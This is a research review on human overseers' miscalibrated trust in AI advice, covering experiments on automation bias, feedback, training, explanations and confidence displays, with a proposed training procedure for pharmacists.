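People who use a system for long enough might learn where it is strong and where it is weak. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) provides some early evidence. In the study, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 questions, covering art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI.

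Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's ability to vary less between types of problem than a person's. Someone who believes this would see little need to check a system's reasoning separately from its knowledge.

Other participants saw the true scores after each set. They adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even at the end, those who had seen accurate agents rated the AI about 0.6 questions higher per set than equally accurate people. Kelly and colleagues ran this experiment in January 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, so the size of these errors may not generalize to overseers today.

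More recent evidence on experienced users is limited. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 participants use Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into a web browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Nearly all had used other chatbots, though two listed only Apple's voice assistant, Siri.

Despite their experience, they had different ideas about how the chatbots worked. Some wrote detailed prompts because they thought these would produce detailed answers, while others kept prompts short because they thought the system missed details in long ones. They had learned mostly from trial and error, friends and social media. None mentioned using guidance from the companies that made the chatbots.

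Participants often blamed their own prompts when Copilot didn't give them what they wanted. This habit could keep overseers from learning what a system does badly, because they blame themselves for its failures. A pharmacist who gets poor advice about a frail patient might reword the question until the advice looks better, and never record that the model handles such cases badly.

Seymour and colleagues interviewed a small group and did not compare the group's beliefs with Copilot's accuracy on different tasks. The study is evidence that experience can leave people with conflicting beliefs, but it doesn't show how many experienced users misjudge a system's reasoning. Experience with clear feedback may improve these judgments more than ordinary use does.

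### How directly the evidence concerns knowledge

None of these experiments isolates whether people trust an AI's reasoning too much because it displays knowledge. Dreyfuss and Raux varied the difficulty of math questions and the strangeness of mistakes, while Mao and colleagues varied an assistant's functions and its rationale. Biswas and colleagues showed that beliefs carry over between tasks, but they varied the AI's accuracy, not whether a task required recall or reasoning. Vafa and colleagues come closest because their questions include both factual and reasoning tasks, but they did not report how much success on the factual tasks raised expectations for the reasoning tasks.

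Good evidence shows that people generalize from one task to another and rely on human patterns when they do. These findings make it plausible that people overestimate an AI's reasoning because it knows a lot, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

A tester could measure how much a display of rare knowledge raises people's estimates of a model's reasoning ability, using the recall and reasoning items from a capability profile. One group of pharmacists would see the model correctly name ten rare drug interactions, and another would see it correctly name ten that every pharmacist knows. Both groups would then predict how many of 100 reasoning items the same model would get right. The answers would be equally accurate and similar in length and style, so if the first group predicted a higher score, the difference would have to come from how much the model appeared to know. If the first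 group predicted 85, the second predicted 75 and the model's true score was 65, seeing the rare interactions would account for half of the first group's overestimate.

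## Training overseers and giving them feedback

An organization can start to correct misplaced trust in AI by teaching its staff about the technology. A typical course might cover what language models can do, how to write prompts and why to check the output. Overseers would learn that models make mistakes, but not how often a particular system is right about a particular kind of task.

### General instruction about AI

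*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary references. The researchers gave half of the physicians ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. They gave the other half the same recommendations, but with deliberate errors added to those for three of the six cases.

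Physicians given ChatGPT's unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group given recommendations with planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Both averages include three cases that had no planted errors for either group. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the remaining cases by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the errors was probably larger still.

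The trial shows that trained physicians still follow bad advice, but not whether the training helped, because every participant had it. The twenty hours of instruction may have halved the loss from bad advice or had no effect. The same limitation applies to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later test of on-screen signals with 72.

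The trial by Qazi and colleagues also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 111 novice medical students. Students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement.

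Training is more often a single lecture than a 20-hour course. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate with the chatbot and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI's influence higher than did students whose accuracy didn't change.

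Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had helped. But 26 students ended up with worse rankings soon after a lecture on AI's limitations. Here too, there was no comparison group without the lecture.

Research on older automated systems gives little reason to expect instruction alone to help much. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects both experts and novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Training might still reduce the bias, but a pharmacist's certificate in AI literacy is weak evidence that they will notice when a model recommends the wrong tablet.

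### Overseers' confidence in their own work

Overseers also have to judge their own ability, because someone who overestimates it may see no reason to ask for help or check again. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews studies of how AI affects people's judgments of themselves. The most direct is *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* by Fernandes and colleagues, who gave logical reasoning problems from a law school admission test to 246 people in one study and 452 in another.

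In the first study, people who used a language model scored about 3 points higher than a reference score for people without one, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. In studies without AI, the people who do worst usually overestimate themselves most, but this pattern was weak or absent among those who used the model. A manager therefore couldn't assume that only the weakest staff needed help judging their own AI-assisted work.

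Other tests give different results. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. On average, they underestimated their scores by between half a question and one question, whether or not they had used AI. Participants who received feedback meant to make them more aware of their own thinking did not make significantly more accurate predictions than the others.

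Lowering overseers' confidence in themselves would not always help. Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more critical thinking, and those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking. But in an experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject good AI advice. Overseers need an accurate view of both their own ability and the system's, which general warnings about either don't give them.

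### Feedback on the system's record

Telling people whether each answer was right has a much clearer effect than general instruction. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and did about as well as chance. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

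In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. How often participants switched to the advisor's answer showed how much they relied on the advisor.

The first experiment had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, 95% switched their answer if the advisor had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same without learning the correct answers, and 90%, 88% and 89% switched, respectively.

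Without feedback, an advisor's record did not affect what students did. They still formed some impression of it, because they later rated the advisor that was always right as making fewer errors than the others.

Jones and colleagues made the third experiment harder for the advisor. They randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and the fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The advisor argued for the wrong answer, so anyone who followed it gave up a correct answer for a mistake. Among the students who had full conversations, these shares did so:

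| Advisor's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students followed an advisor with a good record about three times as often as one with a bad record, which is a sensible response to the evidence. But the good record also made them easier to mislead. Averaged over both kinds of advisor, students followed wrong advice about 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it.

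Feedback taught these students how much to trust the advisor overall, but there is no sign that it helped them notice when a particular answer was wrong. A pharmacist who learns from a hundred checks that a model is excellent at identifying drug interactions will be right to accept more of its warnings, but may also become less able to reject a wrong one.

Knowing the subject gave participants some protection. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the advisor's record could not explain the result, and found that chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but only with participants who started out confident. A true answer was about 1 percentage point more likely than a false one to persuade participants who were 50% confident, and about 17 points more likely to persuade those who were 90% confident, mainly because confident participants who were right were harder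 to talk out of their answers.

The fourth experiment compared chatbots with other participants acting as advisors. Chatbots persuaded people in 83% of conversations and human advisors in 65%. On the last question, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. A better record made little difference for human advisors, who persuaded 51% of people if they had always been right and 45% if they had been right half the time.

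Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI system to behave more consistently than a person, as Kelly and colleagues' participants did, and so treat its record as more informative. Human advisors may also have explained their right answers badly, which would have made their successes less impressive.

Participants relied heavily on the chatbots from the start. When participants disagreed with their advisor in the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the advisor had any track record, chatbots persuaded 83% of them and human advisors persuaded 50%. Many overseers may therefore start with high trust and lower it only when somebody shows them an error. People who design training for overseers should not assume that they start out neutral and gain trust as they see good results.

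### Time pressure and incentives

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of thinking for oneself. Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

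Many participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Without telling them, Shaw and Nave set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

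Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they gave the same answer 80% of the time. That figure overstates how often the chatbot misled them, because its wrong answers were the ones many people think of first. People without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

"Surrender" is a strong word for this result. Someone who finds the puzzles hard and has no feedback may reasonably expect a chatbot to do better, and may still think about the problem before accepting its answer. The accuracy figures show that people followed bad advice, but not how much thinking they did first.

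In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles with it. There was no reliable evidence that hurrying made people worse at telling good advice from bad. But they were poor at this even with unlimited time, when they followed 80% of the right advice they saw and 75% of the wrong advice.

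Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. A hurried pharmacist with a good model may therefore do much better than one with no model, but rarely get the right answer when the model is wrong.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither. This made a large difference to what people did after consulting the chatbot:

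| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |

Sensitivity (d′) calculated from these rates is about 0.3 without payment and feedback and 1.2 with them. People became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Much of the benefit may have come from people working harder on the puzzles. On the one puzzle that everyone did without the chatbot, accuracy was 64.2% for people who got payment and feedback, compared with 42.4% for the rest.

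The puzzles also differ from much of an overseer's work because anyone who stops to think can check a puzzle's answer. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The students who argued with advisors about physics often had no such check, which may explain why feedback changed how much they relied on the advisors overall but didn't help them spot a particular error. Payment and feedback will probably help a pharmacist more with calculating doses than with weighing the risk of a fall.

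Shaw and Nave also found, in each of their first two experiments, that people with higher trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong advice. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often in the first experiment, but in the second the test did not predict whether people followed the AI. Choosing clever overseers is therefore not a reliable substitute for correcting what they believe about the system.

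### The willingness to say "I don't know"

A pharmacist who doubts a recommendation can withhold approval and ask a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how AI advice affects people's willingness to withhold judgment in this way.

In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some also had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

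In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, access to AI also lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as supplying answers they didn't have. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with access to AI.

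In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. People who could choose whether to consult the AI consulted it less often when money was at stake. Among people with AI advice, the payments raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points. But they still declined only 2% to 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% for people who faced the same payments without AI.

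People with AI lost more money than people without it. In the first experiment in which people saw a reminder of the payments before every question, those with AI got 16% of the questions right, got 76% wrong and declined to answer 8%, for an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, for an average loss of about 3 cents. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

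The confidence ratings fit the explanation that people believed the AI. This is simpler than Marcoccia and colleagues' suggestion that people set a lower bar for what counts as knowing enough after they read a fluent answer. With these payments, answering pays off for anyone who has more than a 50% chance of being right, so a person who is 75% sure should answer. People's mistake was to overestimate their chance of being right.

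If that explanation is correct, urging overseers to be humble will help less than showing them how often the system is right about the kind of question they face. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't settle whether trust, saved effort or fluency was responsible. Participants didn't learn during the experiments whether their answers were right, so the results also don't show how quickly feedback would restore their willingness to decline.

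### When the system is usually right

The advice in these experiments was much worse than an overseer would get from a good system. Jones and colleagues told advisors to argue for wrong answers, and Shaw and Nave set their chatbot to be wrong about half the time. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model would get wrong, rather than planting errors. The more capable models they tried, including GPT-5.5, all failed on the hardest film question but often answered the others correctly.

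With a more accurate system, the same behavior can be beneficial. Suppose people treated a better chatbot exactly as participants treated the one in the first experiment by Shaw and Nave. If it were right with probability p, the share of puzzles they solved would be:

accuracy with AI = p × 71.0% + (1 − p) × 31.5%

With the chatbot, people would solve more than the 45.8% of puzzles they solved alone if it were right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would solve 69%. They could solve 95% by copying every answer, so the main problem would be that they didn't use the chatbot enough.

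The experiments are therefore poor evidence that access to AI makes people's work worse overall. They are more informative about how people respond when a system makes an error, which is when an overseer is most needed. People may respond differently to the errors of an accurate system, because they have more reason to trust it and less practice at catching mistakes.

A system that is rarely wrong is also hard to learn about from experience. If it is right 95% of the time, an overseer who checks 20 answers has a 36% chance of seeing no errors. An overseer who learns only from everyday work could see the system build up a long record of successes, and Jones and colleagues found that people were easiest to mislead after such a record.

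### Practicing with failures

Trainers can deal with this shortage of errors by deliberately including errors in practice sessions. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this with 24 people who operated a simulated process plant using an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the aid missed, while others were only told that the aid might fail.

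The people who had experienced missed alarms later monitored the plant more carefully and were less likely to overlook a fault because the aid gave no alarm (an omission error). But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses, and they followed wrong recommendations just as often (commission errors). With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the pattern suggests that practice with one kind of failure may not protect people against another.

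The pharmacist would make an omission error by overlooking a drug interaction because the model didn't mention it, and a commission error by approving the extra blood pressure tablet. Practice with missing warnings might lead the pharmacist to look up more interactions but not to question the tablet. Training should therefore include each kind of failure shown in the system's capability profile, especially wrong recommendations whose facts are all correct.

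The order of successes and failures may matter too. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used an aid before it failed, and found that failures affected them more strongly than good experiences did. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that wrong answers change people's beliefs about language models more often than right ones do.

Introducing a system with a run of successes could leave overseers badly prepared. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, aided by suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

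The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Expertise helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much seeing them first contributed to the later errors.

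If trainers add so many errors that half of the practice answers are wrong, trainees may conclude that the system is wrong half the time and start to reject good advice at work. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling trainees how the practice set differs from real work, and by using a separate, representative set to teach them how accurate the system is.

### A training procedure

The evidence supports teaching overseers about a particular system by having them repeatedly predict how it will do on questions and then showing them the results. The questions can come from the system's capability profile, because its answers to those are already marked.

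1. **Predict.** Before seeing any answers, the trainee estimates the system's chance of being right for each type of task, such as naming drug interactions, working out what caused a symptom and deciding whether to add a tablet.
2. **See the result.** The trainee works through a representative set of answers of each type, decides whether to accept each one, and then learns whether it was right. For each error, the trainer explains whether the system lacked a fact or used its facts badly.
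3. **Score the prediction.** The trainer scores each type of task separately and shows the trainee where the prediction was too high or too low.
4. **Practice with failures.** The trainee judges a second set with extra errors of every known kind, and knows that errors are more common in this set than at work.
5. **Repeat.** The trainee goes through the steps again whenever the developer updates the model.

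The scoring should reward trainees for saying what they really believe. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, does this:

penalty = (predicted chance of being right − result)²

The trainee predicts the chance that the system's answer is right. The penalty is the squared difference between this prediction and the result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A trainee who gives an answer a 90% chance gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. In the long run, the average penalty is lowest when the prediction equals the system's real accuracy.

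Suppose the system is right about 95% of recall questions and 65% of reasoning questions, and a trainee predicts 90% for both. The average penalty for recall will be 0.050, barely above the 0.048 for a prediction of 95%. For reasoning it will be 0.290, well above the 0.228 for a prediction of 65%. The trainee can see from the separate scores that the mistake is almost entirely about reasoning.

None of the studies described here tested the whole procedure. The support for each step varies:

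| Step | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Predict by task type | Kelly and colleagues found that people's estimates of an AI's scores improved over several rounds of estimates and true scores. | Separate predictions will stop trust in recall from spreading to reasoning. |
| See the result | Jones and colleagues found that feedback makes reliance follow the system's record. Shaw and Nave found better rejection of wrong advice when they combined feedback with payment. | Explaining the cause of each error will help trainees spot similar ones. |
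| Score the prediction | Payments for right answers reduced reliance on bad advice in some experiments. | Scoring predictions about the system will have a similar effect. |
| Practice with failures | Bahner and colleagues found fewer omission errors after practice with missed alarms, but no fewer commission errors. | Practice with wrong recommendations will reduce commission errors with language models. |
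| Repeat after an update | No direct test. | Old beliefs will carry over to the new version unless trainees see new results. |

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues provides some evidence against the inference about separate predictions, because participants' beliefs carried over between tasks even though they saw the right answer after every trial. But they finished one task before starting another. Mixing the tasks, so that trainees predict and compare them side by side, might make the differences easier to notice, though this also needs testing.

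An organization with enough overseers can run that test itself by randomly assigning half of them to this procedure and half to a general course of the same length, then comparing how many right and wrong answers each group accepts from a new set. The trials of trained physicians lack this comparison. Planting occasional errors in live work could then show whether any benefit lasts.

Trainees should also see the accuracy figures from the full capability profile, because a short practice set is too small to show reliably how accurate the system is. If the system answers 65% of reasoning questions correctly, it could easily get between 9 and 17 right in a set of 20. A trainee who saw 17 right answers before an update and 11 after it might conclude that the new version was much worse, even if its accuracy had not changed.

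## Choosing which explanations, confidence signals and sources to show

Even a well-trained overseer has to judge each answer from what is on the screen. A designer can show the answer alone or add an explanation, a confidence rating, links to sources or a delay. A useful addition makes the overseer better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just stricter or more lenient.

### Explanations and reasoning traces

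Palod and colleagues compared five displays in their experiment on entrance-exam problems, in which half of the answers were wrong. Each display had its own group of 25 people. One group saw only the AI's answer, and each of the others also saw one of these:

- the reasoning trace that the model, DeepSeek R1, produced before its answer
- a summary of that trace
- an argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards
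- arguments for and against the answer, which that other model also wrote afterwards.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
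| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. Palod and colleagues conclude that both make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, but the figures for traces don't support this, and those for one-sided arguments fit it only a little better. False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, although they write that only the two-sided explanation reduced it.

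Traces and two-sided explanations, which argue both for and against an answer, led to the same overall accuracy. People who read traces accepted more answers than people who saw the answer alone, and the extra answers they accepted were right. People who read two-sided explanations accepted no more answers than that group, but more of the answers they accepted were right. Both displays helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.57 for traces and 0.54 for two-sided explanations, compared with about 0.16 for the answer alone.

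All of these differences could be smaller than they look. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. With so few judgments, chance could easily produce the 7-point difference in how often the groups shown traces and two-sided explanations accepted wrong answers, and even the 6.6-point gain in overall accuracy over showing the answer alone.

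If the differences are real, which display is better depends on the system. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and overseers behave as these participants did. Out of every 100 answers, overseers who read traces would accept 5.4 wrong ones and reject 22.5 right ones. With two-sided explanations, they would accept 4.7 wrong ones and reject 29.1 right ones. For this system, two-sided explanations would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

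The case against an answer can also be uninformative. In one example, the AI solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make on such a problem, none of which the AI had made. A pharmacist who read lists like that all day would probably start to skip them. Two-sided explanations may also mislead people who can already judge the answer. Among participants who said they immediately knew the answer, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who saw both arguments. This comparison probably rests on few judgments, because Palod and colleagues chose problems that most participants couldn't solve.

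Designers shouldn't choose a display by asking users which they find helpful. In 83% of cases, participants said one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model wrote those arguments afterwards. They said the same of traces in 56.5% of cases. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

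### Missing steps in an explanation

Some flaws in an explanation are much harder to notice than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short moral scenario and a model's verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. The verdict came with step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers had sometimes added a contradiction or an invented detail to it, or removed a step. They asked the workers whether the reasoning contained an error.

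Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations that had none, so some of the 39% were probably guesses. Being asked about errors may have made them look harder than people usually do.

Compared with neutral wording, confident wording such as "definitely" or "it is evident that" reduced the odds by nearly 40% that participants would report an error. It had no clear effect on how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

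Participants who trusted the system more were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. But noticing an error is also a good reason to trust the system less, and the correlation doesn't show which came first.

The recommendation for the 88-year-old woman could easily be missing a step. Suppose the model's explanation gives her latest reading, the guideline target and the extra tablet, but leaves out her falls. A pharmacist who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong, because every sentence is true. Park and colleagues also examined the reasoning of six models that interpret images, and found that omissions were the most common error.

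### Whether models should give reasons at all

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that designers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They point out that a reasoning trace may not match the process that produced the answer, but it resembles human thinking, so readers come to see the model as something that thinks. Readers who also believe that machines know more than they do then have a reason to defer to it. Like the pharmacist, they may keep deferring when the model does a task it is bad at.

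Lack and colleagues would rather doctors trust an AI system because good clinical studies show that it helps patients, as they do with a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands. They present no new data, and some of the research they cite is mixed. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, for example, laypeople who saw explanations from language models showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

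People often mistake an explanation for a record of how the model reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine treated its explanations as at least a partial record of that process. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

This is a good argument against using an explanation to find out how a model works, but a weaker one against using it to check an answer. If a model shows how it calculated a dose, a pharmacist can check the arithmetic however the model really arrived at the number. Lack and colleagues reply that even an accurate explanation of a wrong answer may not lead anyone to reject the answer. That is true, but people will probably reject it more often when the flaw is easier to find.

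*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

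The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not noticeably in small and medium ones. Following the line took much less effort than solving the largest mazes unaided, which was hard work. When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw this version.

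In an experiment with 114 people, participants also overrelied less on the AI when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance results partly from people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits.

Suppose that approving a wrong order gives a pharmacist an extra hour of work later, and that a check always finds the error. If 5% of orders are wrong, checking avoids an average of three minutes of later work per order (0.05 × 60). A pharmacist who thought only about time would do a two-minute check and skip a five-minute one. The harm to patients justifies longer checks, but pharmacists are still much more likely to do the check if a designer cuts it from five minutes to two.

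Mazes are an unusually favorable test because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. Dose calculations are similar, since a wrong dose usually comes from a wrong step. Recommendations about frail patients are harder to check, because the statements supporting a bad recommendation can all be true. The maze experiments therefore support showing overseers reasons they can check quickly, but give little support for showing them long arguments about matters of judgment.

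### Confidence signals

A confidence signal can describe the system's general record or the answer on the screen. A general figure, such as 80% accuracy on a benchmark, is the same for every answer, so only a rating of each answer can help an overseer decide which to reject.

In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues reported a trial that combined both kinds of signal for 72 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians' screens could show the model's accuracy on a benchmark together with a rating, from three other models, of its recommendation for the case at hand. The signals raised the physicians' scores by 7.6 points. Because the signals came together, the result doesn't show whether the ratings helped physicians spot particular errors or the benchmark figure made them more careful.

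Ratings from other models help only to the extent that those models make different mistakes. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and three other models check each one. Each checker approves 90% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, all three will approve about 58 right recommendations (80 × 0.9³) and almost no wrong ones (20 × 0.2³, or 0.16). Only about 0.3% of the recommendations all three approve will be wrong.

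Now suppose that six of the 20 wrong recommendations result from a mistake that all three checkers share. All three will approve those six, so about 9.5% of the unanimously approved recommendations will be wrong. An overseer who knows only each checker's accuracy would expect far fewer errors, and would probably review the unanimously approved recommendations, including these six, least carefully.

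Models are likely to make the same mistakes when they learn from much the same text or get the same incomplete information. If the hospital's software sends every model a summary of the woman's chart that leaves out her falls, three more models will probably approve the tablet for the same reason the first one recommended it. A tester can look for shared mistakes by giving the checkers the marked answers from the capability profile and counting how many wrong ones they all approve.

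Showing a system's confidence in its own answers can help too, if the display reflects that confidence accurately, as the wording did in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation. But better-calibrated trust may not lead to better decisions. Palod and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

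### Highlighted words, warnings and withheld answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two pictures of jars. Participants answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

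One group saw ordinary advice, and another saw the same advice with a standing reminder to verify it. A third group saw highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, in strong red below about 37% and pink below about 61%. The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

On the logic questions, participants whose first answer differed from the advice followed it this often:

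| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

All three changes made people follow wrong advice less often. Highlighting and withholding the answer also seemed to make them follow right advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between following right and wrong advice, which was the main measure of appropriate reliance. That result is weak evidence, because Bo and colleagues tested the ratio in 12 comparisons across the two tasks, and one result at p = 0.04 would not be surprising even if none of the displays worked.

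None of the displays improved the ratio for the jars. When the advice left out the final calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards it fell from 91% to 67% for good advice and from 85% to 57% for bad advice. Some people apparently ignored advice that took effort to use, whether or not it was good.

Highlighting is also unreliable because the probability of a word is different from the probability that a claim is true. A model may split its probability between "lowers" and "reduces" when both are correct, and give a high probability to the name of the wrong drug. Participants who saw highlighted words also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

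A reminder is easy to add, but its effect may wear off. Bo and colleagues showed it on only four questions and warn that users may learn to ignore it. A pharmacist who sees the same sentence on forty charts a day, for example, has little reason to keep reading it. Liao and Sundar's warning icon, which was similarly easy to ignore, did not lower trust in false health advice.

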